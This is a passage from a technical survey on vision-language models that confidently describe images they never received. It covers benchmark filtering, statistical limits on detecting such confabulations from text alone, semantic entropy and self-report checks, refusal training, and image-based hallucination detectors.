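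B-Clean also throws away many questions on which the images helped. GPT-5.1 got about 641 MicroVQA questions right with images, and only about 37 of those survived the filter. The other 604 were among the 802 discarded questions, of which it had answered 456 correctly without images. The images therefore raised its total by about 185 correct answers, and about 148 of that gain fell on discarded questions. (This assumes that the accuracies before and after filtering come from the same set of answers.)

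The researchers present B-Clean as a way to compare the candidate models with one another, and they warn against treating its scores as absolute. The comparison also needs some care because some leads are small. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro changed places on two of the three benchmarks, which the researchers take as a sign that text had inflated the original rankings. But the new leads amount to about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM. Gemini-3-Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after B-Clean was applied.

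### Are mirages indistinguishable from real descriptions?

Asadi and colleagues write that a mirage, seen in isolation, is indistinguishable from normal visual reasoning, with "no noticeable differences from outputs generated with access to actual visual input."

The evidence for this claim is the researchers' own inspection of the outputs and the 20 examples in their supplement. They describe no blinded test, though one would be easy to run. The same model would answer the same questions with and without images, and readers who could not see the images would sort the shuffled answers into those written with an image and those written without one. If the readers were right about half the time, that would support the claim.

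"Indistinguishable" could also mean several things, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

Mirages can have the style of a real description, as GPT-5's chest report does. The paper describes the super-guesser's explanations more modestly, as comparable to the reference explanations and "in some cases" indistinguishable from them. A careful reader might therefore have been able to tell some of the others from the references.

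A model can also choose the same answer with and without the image, in which case the chosen letter doesn't show whether it saw the image. The published counts aren't broken down by question, but they limit how often this could have happened. Of the 802 discarded MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 got 456 right without images and about 604 right with them. It must therefore have chosen the same correct option both times on at least 258 questions and at most 456, or between 25% and 44% of the benchmark.

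Matching the details of a particular image is much harder, and the study provides no evidence that mirages do this, since Phantom-0 has no images to match. When different models answered the same question, they often invented incompatible details. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Three models identified the object in a missing astronomical image as Saturn, Mars and the Moon, respectively. Two configurations of Gemini-3-Pro gave different languages for a newspaper, Spanish and Chinese.

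A real slide could match at most one of those two tissue reports. So a mirage that includes details the question doesn't predict, such as a licence number, will usually be wrong about any specific image, even if it reads like a description of one. A checker needs the image to catch such an error, because "BYR 3342" is a plausible licence number.

The researchers' companion system for heart scans addresses this by comparing responses with and without the image, not by reading more closely. Ben-Levi and colleagues also rely on such a comparison, because a mirage can't be observed directly from the output when the model did receive an image.

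### A fault in perception, in benchmarks or in the prompt?

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treats the study as evidence that VLMs don't understand the visual world, and connects it to earlier work describing these models as blind. He infers that jobs that need visual understanding, such as architecture and film editing, are probably safe until entirely new techniques arrive.

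The experiments don't support that much. Removing the image shows what a model does without it, but can't show how well the model would have seen it. Adding the images to MicroVQA raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by 17.7 points and Gemini-3-Pro's by more than twice as much. On all three benchmarks with published counts, Gemini-3-Pro had the highest accuracy of the three candidates with images and the lowest without them, which would be odd if its scores came mainly from text. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* notes that Asadi and colleagues don't dispute that models can process images.

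Some benchmarks do require an image. Lan and colleagues tested seven open models on three other benchmarks, including POPE, which asks whether a named object appears in a photograph. Without the photographs, all seven scored near chance. When the researchers blacked out part of the image or mixed it with noise, most models stayed well above chance. A model can therefore need the image to do well on a benchmark without needing to see all of it clearly.

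A fault in the benchmarks better explains the high scores without images. The super-guesser is the clearest evidence, because a model that cannot process images could do well on ReXVQA only if the questions contained clues to their answers. But such clues can't explain the results on Phantom-0, because its questions have no right answers and the models could have replied that there was no image.

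Perhaps the models were just following instructions. A request to interpret "this chest X-ray" presupposes an X-ray, and many of the study's prompts also mentioned an attachment or demanded an answer. OpenAI had already published some evidence for this explanation in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and measured how often its models tried to answer anyway.

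| Model | Strict output requirements | Lenient output requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

Some of the strict prompts contained instructions such as "Only output an integer," which a model cannot follow while also explaining that the chart is missing. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2's high rate was partly due to prioritizing such instructions over abstaining. This seems to be only part of the explanation, since GPT-5.2 still tried to answer more than half of the questions under lenient requirements, and the output format made almost no difference for GPT-5.1.

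Giving a model permission to abstain may not be enough either. Lan and colleagues removed the images from their questions and added an "unknown" option. InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time, and the other six models almost never did. All seven are fairly small open models, and larger ones might behave differently.

A model that must pick an option from A to E can comply by picking B without seeing anything, but it doesn't have to justify the choice by describing a cell it never saw. Asadi and colleagues found that models often gave such descriptions in their reasoning, and argue that a grounded model should refuse to answer and ask for the missing image.

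Some experimental evidence suggests that models can learn to do this without better vision. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten base models to decline when the image was blank or did not match the question, adjusting only small components added to the language model. Across 15 training runs, the mirage rate on such images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Mirages about blank images disappeared, and most of those that remained involved a wrong image from the right domain. After training, the models also sometimes declined to answer questions about valid images.

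The blank-image result is hard to explain if the original fault was poor perception, since a blank image contains nothing to misperceive. It fits better with a model that had never learned when to stop. Perception does matter when the image is wrong but from the right domain, because the model has to extract enough detail to detect the mismatch.

### Mirage rates in later studies

Later papers report mirage rates for other models but use the term differently. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found rates of 57.3 to 75.0% across 14 VLMs given unrelated or blank images. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) gave MedGemma, Google's medical VLM, increasingly noisy or blurred images. It counted a mirage when the model had answered correctly from the clear image and still gave an answer, right or wrong, once the degradation reached a set threshold.

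By that definition, MedGemma's mirage rate on one set of eye images was 16.0% with blur and 64.8% with noise. On HAM10000, a set of skin images, the rate was 100% with either blur or noise, because the model almost never abstained. But some of these "mirages" were correct answers. With the noisy eye images, 64.8% of the responses committed to an answer and only 37.9% were wrong. Some of the correct answers may have been based on what was still visible in the image.

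The 64.8% rate in that test and the rate above 60% on Phantom-0 therefore measure different things. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested also date from 2025, and their rates varied with the version, the wording of the prompt and the interface. Anyone who wants to know how a newer model handles a failed upload would have to test it with the prompts their own software sends.

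## What a check can learn from the output alone

An output-only check can use the prompt and the model's output, sometimes including token probabilities or repeated answers, but not the image, the hidden states or the model's behaviour when the image changes.

### The limit

Suppose that half of a set of texts are grounded and half are confabulated, all in reply to the same prompt. A check flags some texts as confabulated and passes the rest. Let E be the set of texts that it flags, C(E) the probability that a confabulated text falls in that set, and G(E) the probability that a grounded text does. The check is right when it flags a confabulated text or passes a grounded one, so

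accuracy = ½ C(E) + ½ [1 − G(E)] = ½ + ½ [C(E) − G(E)]

The best check flags the set that makes the gap C(E) − G(E) as large as possible. This largest gap is the total variation distance, or TV. In words, it is the biggest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of texts. It is 0 if both sources produce every text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text. The best possible accuracy is therefore

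½ + ½ TV

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use an equivalent result, Le Cam's lemma, to study how well a detector can tell AI text from human text. In their version, the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 1 − TV. A check reaches this minimum by flagging every text that the confabulating source is more likely to produce. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) had already used TV to show that AUROC can be at most ½ + TV − ½ TV². With a TV of 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 59.5%.

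The mathematics applies to any two sources of text, including a single VLM that sometimes uses the image and sometimes doesn't.

In the extreme case, a model writes the same normal chest report twice, once from a film and once after a failed upload. A check that reads only the prompt and the text must give both reports the same score. It might correctly estimate that such a report has a 10% chance of being confabulated, but it can't tell which of the two is. Token probabilities may differ between the two reports, so a check that also uses them may be able to distinguish the reports. The limit still holds, but TV is then measured between distributions over texts together with their token probabilities.

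Ahmed and colleagues assume that a model without an image averages its answers over the images it predicts for that question. Grounded reports, taken together, are also an average, over the films that a clinic's patients really have. If the predicted mix of films matched the clinic's, the two averages would be the same and TV would be zero. No output-only check could then do better than chance, even if the model read every film perfectly when it had one.

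The same reasoning applies to the eight-digit serial number on an X-ray film. A correct transcription is overwhelming evidence of grounding, but only to someone who can check it against the film. From the text alone, a reader can't tell the correct number from a plausible invented one.

### An enlarged heart

Suppose that the sentence "the heart is enlarged" appears in 30% of grounded answers and 60% of confabulated ones. If a check uses only whether an answer contains this sentence, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.3, and the best accuracy is 65% when the two kinds of answer are equally common. The check reaches this accuracy by flagging every answer that contains the sentence, which catches 60% of the confabulated answers and passes 70% of the grounded ones.

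Confabulations probably make up far less than half of a clinic's reports. Suppose the share is 5%. Out of 10,000 answers, 500 are confabulated, and 300 of those mention an enlarged heart. Of the 9,500 grounded answers, 2,850 also mention one. A "yes" therefore raises the probability of confabulation from 5% to 300/3,150, or about 9.5%. Flagging every "yes" would produce 2,850 false alarms, and a check that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time.

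A check that reads the whole report, rather than one sentence, may do better than 65%. It can't do worse if it uses the text optimally, because it could always ignore everything except the description of the heart.

Many outputs together can reveal a bias that one output cannot. Suppose a software fault affects either all of a day's 100 uploads or none of them. About 30 reports should mention an enlarged heart if the uploads worked, and about 60 if they failed. If the reports are independent, a check that raises an alarm above 45 such reports would be wrong on fewer than 1% of days of either kind. Chakraborty and colleagues show that TV between whole batches approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow, and that the number of texts needed grows in proportion to 1/TV². The 200 repeated requests revealed Gemini-3-Pro's many diagnoses of disease in the same way.

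But judging a batch as a whole helps only if the reports in it share a cause. If 5% of uploads fail at random, the share of reports with an enlarged heart rises from 30% to 31.5%. A clinic would need nearly 4,000 reports for that difference to reach two standard errors, and a few more patients with heart disease could produce the same rise. Even with enough reports to detect the rise, the clinic would not know which ones to distrust.

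### Hedges, contradictions and wording

The simplest check looks for a refusal or a sign of doubt. Ahmed and colleagues applied it to replies from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their judge was a second language model that read each reply but not the image, using a template that Asadi and colleagues wrote for it. The judge found doubt or a refusal in 26.9% of replies about a black image and 7.3% of replies about the correct image.

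A hedge is about 3.7 times as likely when the image is black as when it is not. If 5% of uploads were black, a hedge would raise the probability that an image was black to 16%, while the absence of a hedge would lower it only to 4%. The check catches only descriptions that express doubt, so it misses every mirage, which by definition expresses none.

A judge that can't see the image also misreads some honest responses. Two people labelled 420 responses without knowing the judge's verdicts, and a third settled their disagreements. The text-only judge caught 96% of the responses that the labellers considered mirages, but only 48% of its mirage verdicts matched their labels. In 41 cases it called a response a mirage although the model had acknowledged the problem. One such response described the image as "completely black, with no visible text". Without the image, the judge apparently could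 not tell that this was accurate.

A reader can also look for contradictions without seeing the film. A report that describes clear lungs and then a large pleural effusion must contain a false claim. This check would catch a model that loses track of details it has invented. But each new token depends on the text so far, with or without an image, so a model can describe an imaginary film as consistently as it writes a short story. A model that did use the film can also contradict itself by writing "left" instead of "right".

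A text classifier can detect less obvious patterns. Developers train it on responses labelled as grounded or confabulated, and it learns which words or phrases are more common in each group. It can catch confabulations that share a recognisable pattern, such as reporting enlarged hearts too often, but will miss those worded like ordinary reports. It could also learn to flag reports about skin if most failed uploads in its training data were photographs of moles. To reduce such shortcuts, Ben-Levi and colleagues paired responses to near-identical questions about the same image. They found that a simple word-based classifier performed worse than their best probes of hidden states.

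Token probabilities also indicate the model's confidence in each word. Early scores take the average or maximum of these probabilities, or of the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. *HEDGE* (2025) notes that these scores are sensitive to paraphrasing. For example, when describing a normal lung, a model may split most of its probability between "clear" and "normal", so neither word gets a high probability even though both express the same finding.

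Low probabilities can reveal that a model is inventing a licence number digit by digit, but not that it is inventing "No pleural effusion", because the language prior makes "effusion" very probable after the first two words. In the yellow banana example, model A gave "yellow" a probability of 99.8% with the photograph and 88% without it. Comparing the two would reveal the drop, but an output-only check has access to just one of them, and a model given a slightly blurred photograph of a banana could also give "yellow" 88%.

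### Agreement between repeated answers

If a model is making things up, it may make up something different each time. A checker can therefore send the same request repeatedly, with sampling random enough for the answers to vary, and compare the answers. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. "No collapsed lung" and "no pneumothorax" then count as agreement, even though the words differ.

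If a fraction pₖ of the answers falls in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

*Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025) used base-10 logarithms and 15 answers per question. If all 15 answers agree, the entropy H is 0. A split of 12 to 3 gives 0.22, three groups of five give 0.48, and 15 different answers give 1.18.

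Researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 706 questions about radiological images, all with the images attached. They measured accuracy on a separate answer to each question, sampled with little randomness. When they discarded every question with an entropy above 0.3, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but only 334 questions remained. For GPT-4.1, 499 questions remained, and accuracy rose from 54.8% to a reported 63.8%. The 63.8% seems to be a misprint for 68.3%, which matches both the paper's results for its two datasets and its stated gain of 13.5 points.

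The filter passed 79 of GPT-4o's roughly 341 wrong answers and half of GPT-4.1's (about 158 of 319). It also discarded around 110 questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

The filter did worst where the model was consistently wrong. GPT-4.1 correctly answered only 12.8% of 125 questions about abnormalities. The filter kept 31 of these questions because the answers agreed, but GPT-4.1 was right on only three of them.

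Wienholt and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, not whether images had caused them. Miah and colleagues came closer to the second question with 19,004 pairs of images and questions from ten benchmarks. Each question appeared with its own image, another image from the same domain, one from a different domain, and a black image. A detector had to decide whether the image belonged to the question. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they report these AUROCs:

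| Method | What it compares | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Meanings of sampled answers | 60.6% |
| Lexical entropy | Wording of sampled answers | 63.5% |
| Rephrasing consistency | Answers to four paraphrases of the question | 55.0% |

Ahmed and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the first study, later got 60.4%, 56.4% and 56.5% for similar versions of the three methods on the same model. They also tested VASE, which scored 65.1%, but it alters the image, so it isn't an output-only check.

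These results are only a little better than chance. Miah and colleagues argue that a mirage is a failure on the input side, so measurements of the generated text can't recover evidence that the input never contained. This slightly overstates the case, because an AUROC of 60.6% means the sampled answers contained some evidence that the image was wrong or missing.

The language prior explains many of the hallucinations that repeated sampling misses. Suppose a model given no film reports "no pneumothorax" 95% of the time. In a typical set of 15 answers, 14 would agree, and the entropy would be about 0.11, well below the threshold of 0.3. *HalluScan* (2026) treats low semantic entropy as a sign of factual grounding, but here it would only show that the model strongly expects that answer. Huang (2026) writes in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that agreement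 between samples "supplies no independent witness."

Repeated sampling is more likely to catch a confabulation when the question has many possible answers. A model asked to read a missing licence plate might give 15 different numbers. But a model could also give conflicting answers about a real X-ray because the fracture is faint. Those answers would be uncertain but would still depend on the image.

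### Reading the reasoning and asking the model

Some models write out their reasoning before the answer. An admission there, such as "no film is attached, so I will assume a typical one," would be informative, but a reader can't conclude anything from its absence. In Asadi and colleagues' tests without images, the reasoning often left out the clues the model had used and described an image that would lead to the chosen answer.

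One can also ask the model about the image directly. Miah and colleagues had 14 VLMs label each image as related to the question, unrelated, or blank, and answer the question in the same response. The results for six of them show how widely the models differed. (The last column converts the paper's rates, which are shares of all pairs, into shares of the pairs with a wrong or black image.)

| Model | Correct labels | Wrong or black images labelled "related" |
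|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.8% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.9% | 24% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 47.7% | 12% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 35.1% | 79% |
| BLIP-2 | 25.0% | 100% |

BLIP-2 labelled every image as related. Phi-3.5-Vision rarely labelled a wrong image as related, but only because it labelled nearly everything as unrelated. The labels are useful for the strongest models, and even the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached an AUROC of 82.4%, far above semantic entropy.

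Results depend heavily on how the request is worded. When Ahmed and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the image supported the question before letting it answer, its mirage rate fell from 44.7% to 0.8%, but it also declined 71.4% of the questions that came with the correct image. In Miah and colleagues' test, the same model labelled 85.1% of images correctly.

Self-report probably works better than semantic entropy because the model receives the image and has to answer a question about it. The label can detect a black or badly mismatched image. It was less reliable for wrong images from the same domain, where the AUROC fell to 76.0%.

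But the label describes the input, not the cause of the answer. Model B, for example, calls every banana yellow. If it were shown a photograph of a blue banana, it could correctly confirm that it had received a relevant photograph and still answer "yellow". Huang raises a related problem with methods in which a model writes and answers questions to verify its own draft, since the draft and the answers rely on the same knowledge.

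### Training models to decline

A checker could learn more from a refusal if models refused reliably. Ahmed and colleagues' training method, TIDE (October 2026), aimed to make them do so, and it reduced mirages in their ten base models. It used 3,000 questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, scanned documents and video frames. Each question appeared four times, with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain and an image from another domain. The model had to answer in the first case and decline in the other three.

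The training has two stages. The first trains only the projector to match each question with its own image among five candidates, using no answers. The second keeps the projector fixed and trains small adapters in the language model on the 12,000 examples.

They tested the models on 1,000 new questions, again with four images each. GPT-5.5 judged the responses using a written caption of the image shown to the model. This judge agreed with the human labels better than the text-only judge did, but it also overestimated mirages. The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

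| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages about a black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages about an image from another domain | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages about a wrong image from the same domain | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image, but the model declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row averages four runs that used the same model and method and differed only in the random seed. The share of valid questions they wrongly declined ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and runs with fewer mirages tended to decline more of them. Two runs of InternVL3-8B differed even more. From the first run to the second, the mirage rate fell from 13.5% to 2.9%, but the share of valid questions declined rose from 6.2% to 44.3%, and accuracy on valid questions fell from 49.6% to 35.9%.

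In further experiments with the second stage, fine-tuning on correct images alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding black images eliminated mirages about black images but left the rate for both kinds of wrong image at 91.6%. With all four kinds of example, the overall rate was 6.1%.

Training the model on unanswerable questions about valid images, to teach refusal in general, left the mirage rate at 77.3%. The model apparently had to be trained on invalid images to learn to decline them.

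The learned behaviour carried over to MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, where the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. It also persisted when the prompt told the model to answer directly. That instruction doubled the untrained model's mirage rate to 89.9%, but raised the trained model's only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

### When a trained model doesn't refuse

If a model usually declines bad images, an answer without a refusal becomes evidence that the image was suitable. The size of the effect depends on the ratio

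P(no refusal | correct image) / P(no refusal | bad image)

By the text-only judge's figures, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 92.7% of questions with the correct image and 73.1% with a black image, a ratio of 1.3 to one. After training, it answered about 85% with the correct image and produced mirages for about 0.4% of black images. If those mirages were its only answers to black images, the ratio is about 200 to one.

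For a wrong image from the same domain, the trained model's ratio is only 3.5 to one. If 5% of a clinic's uploads were another patient's film, an answer without a refusal would lower the probability of a mix-up to about 1.5%. This is useful, but some mix-ups would still get through, and a doctor would find them harder to spot in the text than other errors.

These ratios are specific to a particular model and kind of failure. A checker who doesn't know which version wrote a report can't use them, because even the random seed made a large difference. The tests also used black images in place of missing ones, so they don't measure the rate for an upload that delivers no image at all.

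A model could decline every bad image and still give every suitable film the same report, so even a perfect record of refusals wouldn't show that it uses the images it accepts. Some evidence suggests that declining bad images and using good ones are separate skills. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was much better at declining bad images, but Ahmed and colleagues found no measurable improvement on HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the image. The model's accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference well within sampling error.

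### Better than chance

Most output-only checks do beat chance. Semantic entropy removed most of GPT-4o's wrong answers about radiology, and the best self-reports identified nearly nine images in ten. Semantic entropy's AUROC of 60.6% implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.11, but the true distance could be larger, and a better detector might find differences that this one missed. Chakraborty and colleagues also argue that detection becomes easier as texts get longer, which could help with a full report.

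A check on the output alone can help decide which reports a person should look at first. It can't prove whether a particular report is grounded or confabulated, because the same text can come from either source, even if it is more common from one of them.

In Ahmed and colleagues' test, a semantic entropy filter on the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered the mirage rate on bad images from 44.7% to 27.7% but raised the share of valid questions declined from 1.6% to 20.0%. Suppose a service receives 10,000 images, of which 500 are black or wrong in the same proportions as in the test. The filter would stop about 85 mirages and decline about 1,750 more valid questions. About 140 mirages would still pass, along with 7,600 responses to valid images, all with entropy scores below the threshold.

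## Checking the description or the question against the image

A checker who has the image can check every claim in a description against it to find out which are true. This doesn't show whether the model used the image, since a description written after a failed upload can still pass the check.

### One caption, claim by claim

Suppose a VLM writes, "Two yellow bananas lie beside a mug labeled LONDON. The coffee in it is hot." The photograph shows three yellow bananas beside a mug labeled LISBON. The camera was level with the table, so the inside of the mug isn't visible.

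The checker first splits the caption into claims that make sense on their own, for example by replacing "it" with "the mug". For each claim, the checker then looks for the relevant part of the photograph and gives a verdict.

| Claim | Evidence in the photograph | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| There are bananas | Bananas in the foreground | True |
| There are two of them | Three bananas | False |
| They are yellow | Yellow skins | True |
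| They lie beside a mug | A mug next to the bananas | True |
| The mug says LONDON | The letters LISBON | False |
| The mug contains coffee | None, because the inside is out of view | Cannot tell |
| The coffee is hot | None | Cannot tell |

A checker that grades whole sentences would mark the first one false, although three of its five claims are true.

Early automatic checks covered only objects. CHAIR (2018) counts the objects that a caption names but the image's annotations don't list. If a caption names a dog, a ball and a bench and the annotations list only the dog and the ball, one object in three counts as hallucinated, even if the annotators overlooked the bench. An object detector can supply the list instead, but Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalDec-Bench* that the score then depends on which objects the detector can recognise.

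POPE (2023) measures how well a VLM answers yes-or-no questions about objects, such as "Is there a bench in the image?" It does not check a caption that the model has already written.

### Finding the wrong sentence

Many newer checkers are VLMs, which can in principle judge any kind of claim. Saito and colleagues built HalDec-Bench to measure how well VLMs do this. Human annotators labelled about 104,000 sentences as correct or incorrect and found errors in 16,800 of them. The benchmark leaves out sentences that annotators marked "unknown", for example because an object was too small to recognise.

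Each detector received an image and one sentence, and scored how well they matched from 0 to 100. The table gives AUROCs for captions by four of the models. The last column gives the average across all eight caption writers in the main comparison.

| Detector | ShareGPT captions | GPT-4o captions | GPT-5 captions | Gemini-3-Pro captions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripletCLIP | 50.7% | 53.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
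| Llama-4 (400B) | 81.1% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 53.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 60.4% | 77.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 85.2% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 54.2% | 79.8% |

Gemini-3-Pro had the best average. TripletCLIP, a small model trained to match images with text, did little better than guessing.

Better captioning models made fewer errors, but their errors were harder to detect. ShareGPT made an error in 26.6% of its sentences and GPT-5 in 6.5%. Saito and colleagues suggest that strong models interpret most scenes correctly, so their remaining mistakes are subtle. A detector that does well on an older model's captions may therefore do much worse on a newer model's.

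The detectors were especially poor at detecting wrong counts and wrong directions, such as which way an object faces. They also gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not they were correct, even though each detector was given one sentence at a time without its position. Saito and colleagues think this may be because captions often open with general overviews of the scene, which are common in training data.

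### Finding the wrong words

A doctor who learns that a sentence contains an error still has to find it. Saito and colleagues told models that a sentence was wrong and asked which part. The best model, Llama-4, located only 24.2% of the wrong segments on average.

*GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) asks models to explain the error and draw a box around the part of the image that reveals it. For the mug, a model should say that the lettering reads LISBON and draw a box around the letters. The test set has 5,606 sentences about 2,569 images, taken from HalDec-Bench's incorrect pairs. Human annotators supplied the reference explanations and boxes.

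Each box's score was its overlap with the annotators' box, calculated as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. GPT-5 reached an overlap of at least 30% in 34.1% of cases, but at least 50% in only 17.4%. Qwen3-VL-30B did better at the stricter threshold, with 22.8%. A smaller model trained on about 35,000 human-annotated examples reached at least 30% overlap in 42.6% of cases and at least 50% in 30.2%.

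GPT-5's explanations scored 70 out of 100, the same as GPT-5-mini's and higher than the open models'. GPT-5 was also the grader, so its score could be too generous. In the published examples, some models found the phrase that was wrong but drew the box imprecisely, while others drew a plausible box but gave a partly incorrect explanation. Most models' boxes were typically about the right size, so Gao and colleagues attribute many of the failures to misplaced boxes.

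*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which detectors had to estimate the probability that each character in a response belonged to a hallucination. They also had to sort the errors into five types: invention, mischaracterisation, misreading, miscounting and other. The 20,000 responses were in English, French, Italian and Chinese. Most came from five VLMs, and people wrote the other 1,600 with deliberate errors. Some of the photographs show unusual objects, such as a three-legged cat, and the questions ask about the unusual feature.

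The organisers compared the probability each detector gave each character with the share of annotators who marked it. The best systems reached an average rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 means both put the characters in the same order. The organisers also measured overlap by dividing the number of characters that both the detector and at least one annotator marked by the number that either marked. If the annotators marked 40 characters and a detector marked 30, with 20 in common, the overlap would be 20/50, or 0.4. The best average overlap was 0.51.

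*Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a detector that combines two checkers. The first is a VLM with 4 billion parameters, which receives the image, the question and the finished response. For each token in the response, a small classifier reads the VLM's hidden states for that token and the one before it, then assigns one of the five error types or "none". The second checker is a VLM with 397 billion parameters, prompted to list the hallucinated phrases. The detector averages the two results, with a weight of 80% on the small model and 20% on the large one. In some versions, both models also received text extracted from the image by a separate program.

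The final entry had a correlation of 0.487 and ranked between sixth and eighth in the four languages when the error types also counted. On the hidden test set, the small trained model alone scored 0.454 and the large untrained one scored 0.355.

These scores are less impressive than they look because the scoring gives a perfect score when neither the annotators nor the detector mark anything. Schwartz reports that a detector that marked nothing would have scored 0.287 on the validation data.

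The hidden states in this system come from the model that reviews the text, not the one that wrote it. They can help detect a false claim, but they don't record how the model that wrote the text produced it.

The annotators also disagreed a lot. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) found that 80 to 86% of the characters marked as hallucinated had been marked by just one of the three annotators. Annotators sometimes marked true statements, such as a correct guess at where a photograph was taken, because nothing in the picture explicitly showed the location. So a detector can lose points for accepting a claim that is true but hard to verify.

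Ehsan and colleagues' system came first in French, Italian and Chinese. It used five VLM judges from four model families and kept every character that at least two of them marked. It matched the annotators better on misreadings and miscounts than on inventions and mischaracterisations, whereas HalDec-Bench's detectors did poorly on numbers. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. A wrong number is often a single word, so once a detector finds it, it is fairly clear which characters to mark.

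### Errors that the checker shares

A VLM used as a checker also has a language prior. If the describing model calls a green banana yellow because bananas usually are, the checker might accept the claim for the same reason.

Saito and colleagues tested Llama-4 for this bias by pairing each sentence with a random image, which gave the model little useful visual information, and measuring the probability it assigned to the sentence. The incorrect sentences tended to get higher probabilities than the correct ones, and the pattern was similar with the right image. This makes sense if captioning models often make mistakes by describing what is usual instead of what is in the image.

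Llama-4 still had an AUROC of about 81% on captions from ShareGPT and LLaVA. If it had judged sentences only by how probable they sounded, it would have preferred the incorrect ones and scored below 50%. The prior probably biases its judgements towards familiar errors but doesn't fully determine those judgements.

Neither Saito and colleagues nor the other detector studies discussed here report how many wrong verdicts the prior caused. Measuring this would require running the checker with and without the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) proposes such a comparison. Even if the two runs differ, the judge may not have used what the image showed, since *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) found that irrelevant images also changed judges' answers.

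The risk should be greatest when a model checks its own work, because the checker is likely to share the expectations that led to the errors and so miss more of them. In HalDec-Bench, Gemini-3-Pro's AUROC fell to 54.2% on its own captions. But every other detector also did badly on those captions, with the best reaching only 62.2%, so most of the drop seems to come from how subtle the errors were. GPT-4o scored 58.2% on its own captions, compared with 65.5% for Gemini-2.0-flash, a detector with a similar overall average.

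Combining scores from different models often improves error detection. Averaging the scores from GPT-5-mini and the smaller Llama-4 detected errors better than using either model's scores alone for seven of the eight caption writers, all except Llama-4 itself.

Some checks work without the image. The judge that Ahmed and colleagues used to count mirages read a caption of each image. When they gave it the images instead, its verdict changed in only 255 of 12,000 cases. But every case in the test involved a black or mismatched image, which even a short caption would reveal. A caption would not help with checking details it leaves out, such as whether the lettering on a mug reads LONDON.

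### Checking the question before the answer

A service can also compare the image with the question before the VLM writes anything, and refuse the request if they don't match. Miah and colleagues developed such a check, TC-LIA (Text-Conditioned Layer-wise Internal Alignment). It uses a separate 32-layer vision encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and keeps the encoder's weights frozen.

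1. CLIP turns the question into a vector, t.
2. The vision encoder produces a vector for each patch of the image at each layer. The question has no effect on these vectors.
3. TC-LIA converts every patch vector into the same space as t, using the conversion that CLIP learned for its last layer. For earlier layers this is only an approximation.
4. It computes the cosine similarity between each patch and t, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
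5. At each layer it averages the ten highest similarities. Ten patches may be enough to pick up a small detail, such as a mug in the corner of a kitchen.
6. It measures how this average changes over the 32 layers and combines the results into one score.

The score is

S = 0.50 f + 0.25 late + 0.15 (late − early) + 0.10 slope

where f is the similarity between the question and the whole image at the end of the encoder. "Early" and "late" are the averages from step 5 over the first and last 16 layers, and the slope comes from a straight line fitted through all 32. If S is above a threshold, the VLM may answer. Otherwise the service refuses.

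In a diagnostic test on five of the benchmarks, the average similarity began at 0.11 to 0.12 whether or not the image was relevant. It rose to about 0.20 for relevant images and stayed between 0.12 and 0.14 for unrelated ones. In an invented example, a relevant image has f = 0.27, late = 0.18 and early = 0.12. Without the slope, its score is 0.135 + 0.045 + 0.009 = 0.189. An unrelated image with f = 0.15, late = 0.13 and early = 0.12 scores 0.109.

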